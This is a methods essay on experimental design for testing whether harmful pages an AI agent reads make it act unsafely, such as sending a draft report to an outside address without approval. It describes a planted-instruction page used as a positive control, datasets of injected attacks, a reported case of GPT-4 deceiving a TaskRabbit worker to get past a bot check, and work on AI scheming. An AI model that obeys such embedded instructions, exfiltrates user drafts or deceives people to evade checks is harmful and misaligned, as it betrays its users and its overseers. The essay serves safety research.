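None of the seven studies compares a harmful page with a matched harmless one and then measures whether the agent acts differently in an unrelated situation that matters. The methods to do this already exist. Suppose a team wants to know whether harmful pages make the agent more likely to send the unapproved email. The team lets the agent work on its report about the payment company until it asks to open a link. The software then saves the agent's state, makes many copies of it and randomly gives each copy one of five results.

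| Version | What comes back when the agent opens the link | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No page | A notice that the page failed to load | Measures the effect of reading any page |
| Matched harmless page | Forum tips on photographing protected birds | Control for the page on poaching |
| Harmful, unrelated to the report | Forum tips on poaching protected birds | Main test |
| Harmful, related to the report | Forum tips on tricking elderly customers | Tests whether a link to the task matters |
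| Explicit instruction | A page telling the agent to email its draft to the outside address | Tests whether the experiment can detect a change |

Each copy then finishes its research, writes the draft and decides about the email. Every copy has already chosen the same link, so differences in what agents choose to read can't explain the result the way they could on Chirper.ai. The link's title has to be vague enough to fit all five versions, because an obvious mismatch might make the agent suspicious.

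The related page needs its own harmless twin, such as tips on serving elderly customers well, and the twin must offer the agent about as many leads to follow. In experiments in *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), a search agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage it read didn't mention any party but gave the governor's name, which the agent used in its next search. If only the harmful page contains a useful name, the agent may produce a different report, which could affect the email for reasons unrelated to harm.

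There is also reason to include a few harmless pages that are as peculiar as the harmful ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a small Llama model on harmless but strange material. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on scatological themes. These results come from training, which is different from reading.

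The version with an explicit instruction checks whether the agent can be made to send the email. If nothing could make it do so, equal rates after the other pages would mean very little. The near-zero rates in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* are informative partly because the same measure exceeded 50% when the model was told to imitate the harmful text. But agents often ignore planted instructions, so this check can fail even when the measurement works. Adding a version in which the user casually approves the address would at least show that the task can end in an email and that the log records it.

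### Saving and restarting a run

Collecting finished runs and reading them for causes takes much less work than executing counterfactuals. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this method can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Their example is a collection of 24,000 agent runs that included planted attacks. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% had reached the agent through responses from online services rather than local files, but 84.6% of the labeled tasks delivered their attacks that way. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the two routes.

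One proposed standard is to save a run partway through, change only the history the agent sees, and continue, and also to measure whether the saved state restores the run. A test with 24 saved states used a fixed program in place of a model, in an environment where tools fail at random. Restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, although the snapshots were identical. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream that determined when tools failed. Saving that position removed every divergence.

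The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. An exposure study can still compare versions fairly if they all start from the same restored copy, even when that copy differs from the original run. If the team restores a separate copy for each version, perhaps on different machines, it has to check that the copies start out the same.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies whether changing one action can rescue a failed run. It compares each changed run with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action after the same kind of restart. Agents sometimes do better on a second try by chance, and the placebo measures how often. The harmless version of the email experiment should go through the same restart as the harmful version. The original run is a poor control, especially if the team picked it because the agent had sent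 the email. Agents restarted from such a run would tend to send the email less often, whatever they read.

The team should also generate many continuations of each version from the branch point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this resampling and reports that, by comparison, inserting text the model hadn't produced itself had small and unstable effects on decisions. The team should therefore let the agent produce its own reaction to the page instead of scripting a disgusted remark for it.

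A harmful page may have influenced an agent even if the run ends the same way with and without it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a simple four-step process in which one step strongly affects the outcome. In about one run in ten, changing that step makes no difference because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel exactly. Similarly, a harmful page could make an agent more careless with addresses but also more likely to check with the user, leaving the outcome unchanged.

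### One outcome that nobody has to interpret

The team should name one primary outcome and one main comparison before the experiment. Here the outcome is whether the agent sends the draft to the outside address without asking, and the comparison is between the page on poaching and the page on photography. The team can also record deleted files, the tone of the report and the number of questions the agent asks the user, but if any of these could be reported as the main result, a false positive is likely. Preregistration was meant to fix this problem in psychology studies.

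Plans sometimes have to change, and readers can allow for that if they know about it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp disclose that they chose which of two analyses was primary after seeing both results. They had also decided, before calculating any outcomes, not to rank the routes of attack if fewer than three categories survived their checks. Only two did, so they did not rank them.

Researchers can determine the primary outcome from an email log without a judge model, which is a large advantage because small choices in scoring can change a result severalfold. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The share of answers scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, a difference larger than the effect many exposure studies would hope to detect.

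If the team wants to score something that needs judgment, such as the report's tone, the judge should not see the page or the version's name. People should score a sample under the same conditions. Even high agreement with people is not enough. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenarios in one deception test lacked the facts needed to say what was true, although the test's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with humans.

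Every copy that received a page stays in the count, including those that refuse to continue, because dropping them can create a false effect. Suppose 4,000 copies open the page on poaching. The paper might report that 120 sent the email, 3,600 asked first or left it unsent, and 280 stopped before the decision. Readers can then see the rate of unsafe emails (3%) and the share of users who never got a report (7%).

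The paper should give raw percentages as well as any standardized measure. A rise from 2% to 3% means one more unapproved email in every 100 runs, but it sounds alarming as a 50% relative increase and negligible as a Cohen's d of about 0.06.

### How many runs?

Detecting that rise takes a lot of runs. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

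n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 3,800 independent runs of each version.

With 100 runs of each, the study could only detect a much larger difference. If the agent sent two emails after the control page, it would have to send nine after the harmful page for the difference to be significant on the usual test, a gap of seven percentage points. A gap of four points would be enough only if the control runs produced no emails, and a stricter exact test would then require six. A true rise of one point would therefore reach significance only in a sample that overstated it at least fourfold.

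Seeing no unsafe actions in a set of runs is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible, roughly 3/n. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports zero misaligned answers out of 105 in several conditions, and a true rate of 2.8% would produce that result one time in 20. Those 105 answers came from 35 questions, each asked with three sets of advice, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent runs with no events.

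### Pages and tasks as samples

The 3,800 runs must be independent, and copies of one saved state are not independent evidence about harmful pages in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark made this objection to language experiments that tested a few words and drew conclusions about all words. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended it to social psychology in 2012, showing that studies can produce far too many false positives when they ignore the sampling of their materials.

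Results can vary widely with the materials used. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* used ten sets of harmful advice, and for financial advice the gap between examples and documents ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points across the sets. A team that had written only one set could have published either figure with a narrow interval. The paper's intervals account for the sampling of both questions and sets of advice.

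*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply statistics to tests of language models. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Miller also shows how to get some precision back by pairing. Some tasks tempt the agent to send the email far more than others, and if each version runs on different tasks, those differences add noise. Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of it. Adapted to this experiment, Miller's formula for the number of page–task pairs is

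n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the average effect to detect, ω² is the variance of the true effect between pairs, σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between repeats in the two versions, and K is the number of repeats per pair.

Suppose in nine tasks out of ten the agent never sends the email, whichever page it reads. In the tenth, it sends it 20% of the time after the harmless page and 30% after the harmful one. The average rates are again 2% and 3%. The table gives rounded requirements for 80% power.

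| Design | Page–task pairs | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs in each version, one run each | 3,800 in each version | 3,800 |
| Same pairs in both versions, one run each | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Same pairs, 10 runs each | 360 | 3,600 |
| Same pairs, 50 runs each | 130 | 6,500 |
| Same pairs, unlimited runs | 70 | Unlimited |

Pairing reduces the number of runs in this example by about a fifth. Repeating each pair ten times reduces the number of pages and tasks the team must prepare from 3,000 to 360 and adds only 600 runs. Further repeats help less and less, and no number of them can make up for having fewer than about 70 pairs. With ten pairs, the differences between pairs would leave a standard error of nearly one percentage point, as large as the effect.

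The team should also resist lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under study.

Finding several hundred harmful pages is realistic. Nawal and colleagues collected 1,405 real pages for their 320 harmful requests, mostly by automated search, and used saved copies so that the text stayed the same. Some of these pages argue against the harmful act or only discuss it, but at least 765 supply some or all of the requested content. An exposure study would take more work because it would also need a harmless twin for each page. It should use a fresh page for each task where it can, because 360 tasks that share ten pages still provide evidence about only ten pages.

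Models are harder to sample because there are only a few leading developers, and several sizes of one company's model may share the same quirks. A team that tests five models should report each one's results separately and name the models in its conclusion, instead of treating their average as a fact about AI agents in general.

### Claiming that a page has no effect

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that there is no effect. If the agent sends two emails in 100 runs after each page, the estimated effect is zero. But the 90% interval extends from about −3.3 to +3.3 points, so the rate could have more than doubled.

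A claim of no effect therefore needs a smallest effect of interest, chosen before the experiment. Suppose the team decides that a change of less than one percentage point doesn't matter. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of one point or more. The result usually passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1 percentage points. With 4,000 independent runs of each version, 80 emails after the harmless page and 84 after the harmful one would give an estimate of +0.1 points and an interval from about −0.4 to +0.6, which passes.

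With a margin of one percentage point and true rates of 2% for both versions, about 3,400 runs of each give an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples that number to over 13,000. The margin should depend on the harm and on how often the decision comes up. An increase of one point means 100 extra emails in 10,000 decisions, which may be tolerable if the drafts are routine and intolerable if they contain medical records.

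Researchers can also use equivalence tests to compare restored runs with the originals. Developers often run models on their own servers, where outsiders can't control every source of randomness, so a restored run may never match the original exactly. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to show that restored and original runs behave alike on average, within a margin set beforehand.

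### Model versions, records and outside replication

A model's public name may not refer to a fixed version. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* notes this about the closed models it tested, and its researchers recorded the date and raw output of each run. An exposure study should use dated versions where companies offer them, and run all five versions of the experiment in random order over the same period. If the harmful pages all ran in March and the harmless ones in April, an update in between could look like an exposure effect. The study should also include at least one open-weight model so that others can repeat part of the experiment years later, after companies have withdrawn the other models.

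The team should release the full trajectories, with every page, tool output and action, including for runs that stopped early. Outsiders can then recount the emails, have another judge assess the reports and look for signs that the agent suspected a test. Gupta and colleagues recommend writing down two to five rival explanations before the experiment and reporting afterwards which ones survive. Rival explanations for the email might include the page's length, its oddness and the agent's suspicion that it was being tested.

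Good records would also help after real incidents, such as the unauthorized installations by the university lab's agent. Mahale proposes a specification for records that would allow such an analysis. They would include the random draws behind each decision. The EU's AI Act will require logs for many high-risk systems from December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

An independent team should then repeat the experiment. Rerunning the original files mainly checks for mistakes in the code. A replication with new pages and tasks, written by people with no stake in the result, is much better evidence that the finding extends beyond the original materials. Priming research shows why independence matters, since every successful close replication in that field involved an original author.

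### Is this too expensive?

The main comparison takes about 7,200 runs per model in the paired design with ten repeats. That would cost $3,600 per model at an illustrative 50 cents per continuation, or $36,000 at $5. Branching saves money because all the copies share the work done before the link. Most of the other versions can be smaller. If the explicit instruction raises the rate from 2% to 30%, for example, about 25 independent runs would usually be enough to detect the increase.

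Experiments on this scale already exist. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent on 1,000 questions. For each document the agent had read, they deleted the document and replayed the rest of the run, which gave them 23,322 observations. Their agent was a small model that could search at most four times per question, so a similar study of an agent that works for hours would cost far more.

A team with less money can study only the riskier tasks. In the example above, all the emails came from one task in ten. Testing only such tasks, where the rate rises from 20% to 30%, would take about 290 independent runs of each version instead of 3,800. The team would have to identify those tasks in separate trial runs, and the result would apply only to them. Alternatively, the team could keep the small study and make a smaller claim. A hundred runs of each version are plenty to detect an effect of 30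 percentage points, and it would be useful to report that no effect of that size appeared.

The time that thorough controls take is a better objection to requiring them than the money. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize weak controls in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They concede that new models appear every few months and that testing every possible control could delay a study until it has little impact. They accept releasing rougher results early in some cases but think the field has put too much weight on speed. For research on exposure, a reasonable compromise is to publish a pilot study at once, label it as a pilot, and avoid saying that exposure causes the later behavior.

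### Is one vivid failure enough?

A single failure shows that an agent can fail, but not that something it read caused the failure. Suppose an agent sends an unapproved email in 2% of runs regardless of what it reads. A researcher who watches 100 runs in which the agent reads a thread about fraud has an 87% chance of seeing it send the email at least once. An account of that run would be disturbing, especially if the agent had remarked on the thread shortly before, even though the thread didn't cause the failure.

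Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute compare such stories to research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected striking examples like this without establishing how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

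Experimenters can just as easily prompt an AI agent toward the behavior they are studying. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to block bots. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. In an exposure study, the equivalent would be asking the agent to continue "in the spirit of" what it has read.

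Another suggested check is to repeat the experiment with a harmless story. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may switch between them, and people find this sinister. A model given conflicting advice about which dessert to recommend might switch just as often, and nobody would worry. In the email experiment, the harmless version replaces the poaching tips with tips on bird photography. If the agent sends the email equally often in both versions, the poaching tips don't explain it.

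The best argument for acting on a single failure is that waiting can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They argue that weak evidence can justify action, such as monitoring or outside testing, as long as nobody describes the evidence as strong. Summerfield and colleagues also reject the idea that if a possible outcome is grave, any kind of data should count as evidence for it.

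Some remedies for the unsafe email don't depend on its cause. After one failure, a developer can require approval for every message to an outside address, which will help whether the agent was influenced by a page or made an unrelated mistake. Filtering out upsetting pages, however, could make the agent worse at legitimate research on fraud or abuse, and it would prevent no unsafe emails if the pages weren't causing them. A developer should want the controlled comparison before adding such a filter.

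### From "possible" to "general and lasting"

How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Gupta and colleagues likewise distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and why the behavior happens. They count a condition in the prompt as a possible cause. The claim that an agent sent an email after reading a page is therefore about behavior, while the claim that it sent the email because of the page is causal and needs an intervention. A finer scale is useful for claims about exposure.

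| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Possible: an agent can act this way after reading such a page | One fully recorded run |
| Reading matters: opening the page changes how often the agent acts this way | Many restarted runs with and without the page |
| Harmfulness matters: the page has an exposure effect in this setting | A matched harmless page, random assignment, one outcome fixed in advance and every run counted |
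| General: harmful pages have this effect across settings | Many pages and tasks analyzed as samples, models from several developers, and an outside replication with new materials |
| General and lasting: the effect continues after the agent moves on | The same evidence after long unrelated work, with no further mention of the page, and again after the software has summarized the context or started a new session |

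A claim of no effect needs equally broad evidence. Passing an equivalence test with one page and one model shows only that the page had no important effect on the model in the tasks tested.

An effect can also last without being general. If it persists through an agent's saved notes, a study of that agent could justify calling the effect lasting, but only for agents with the same kind of memory.
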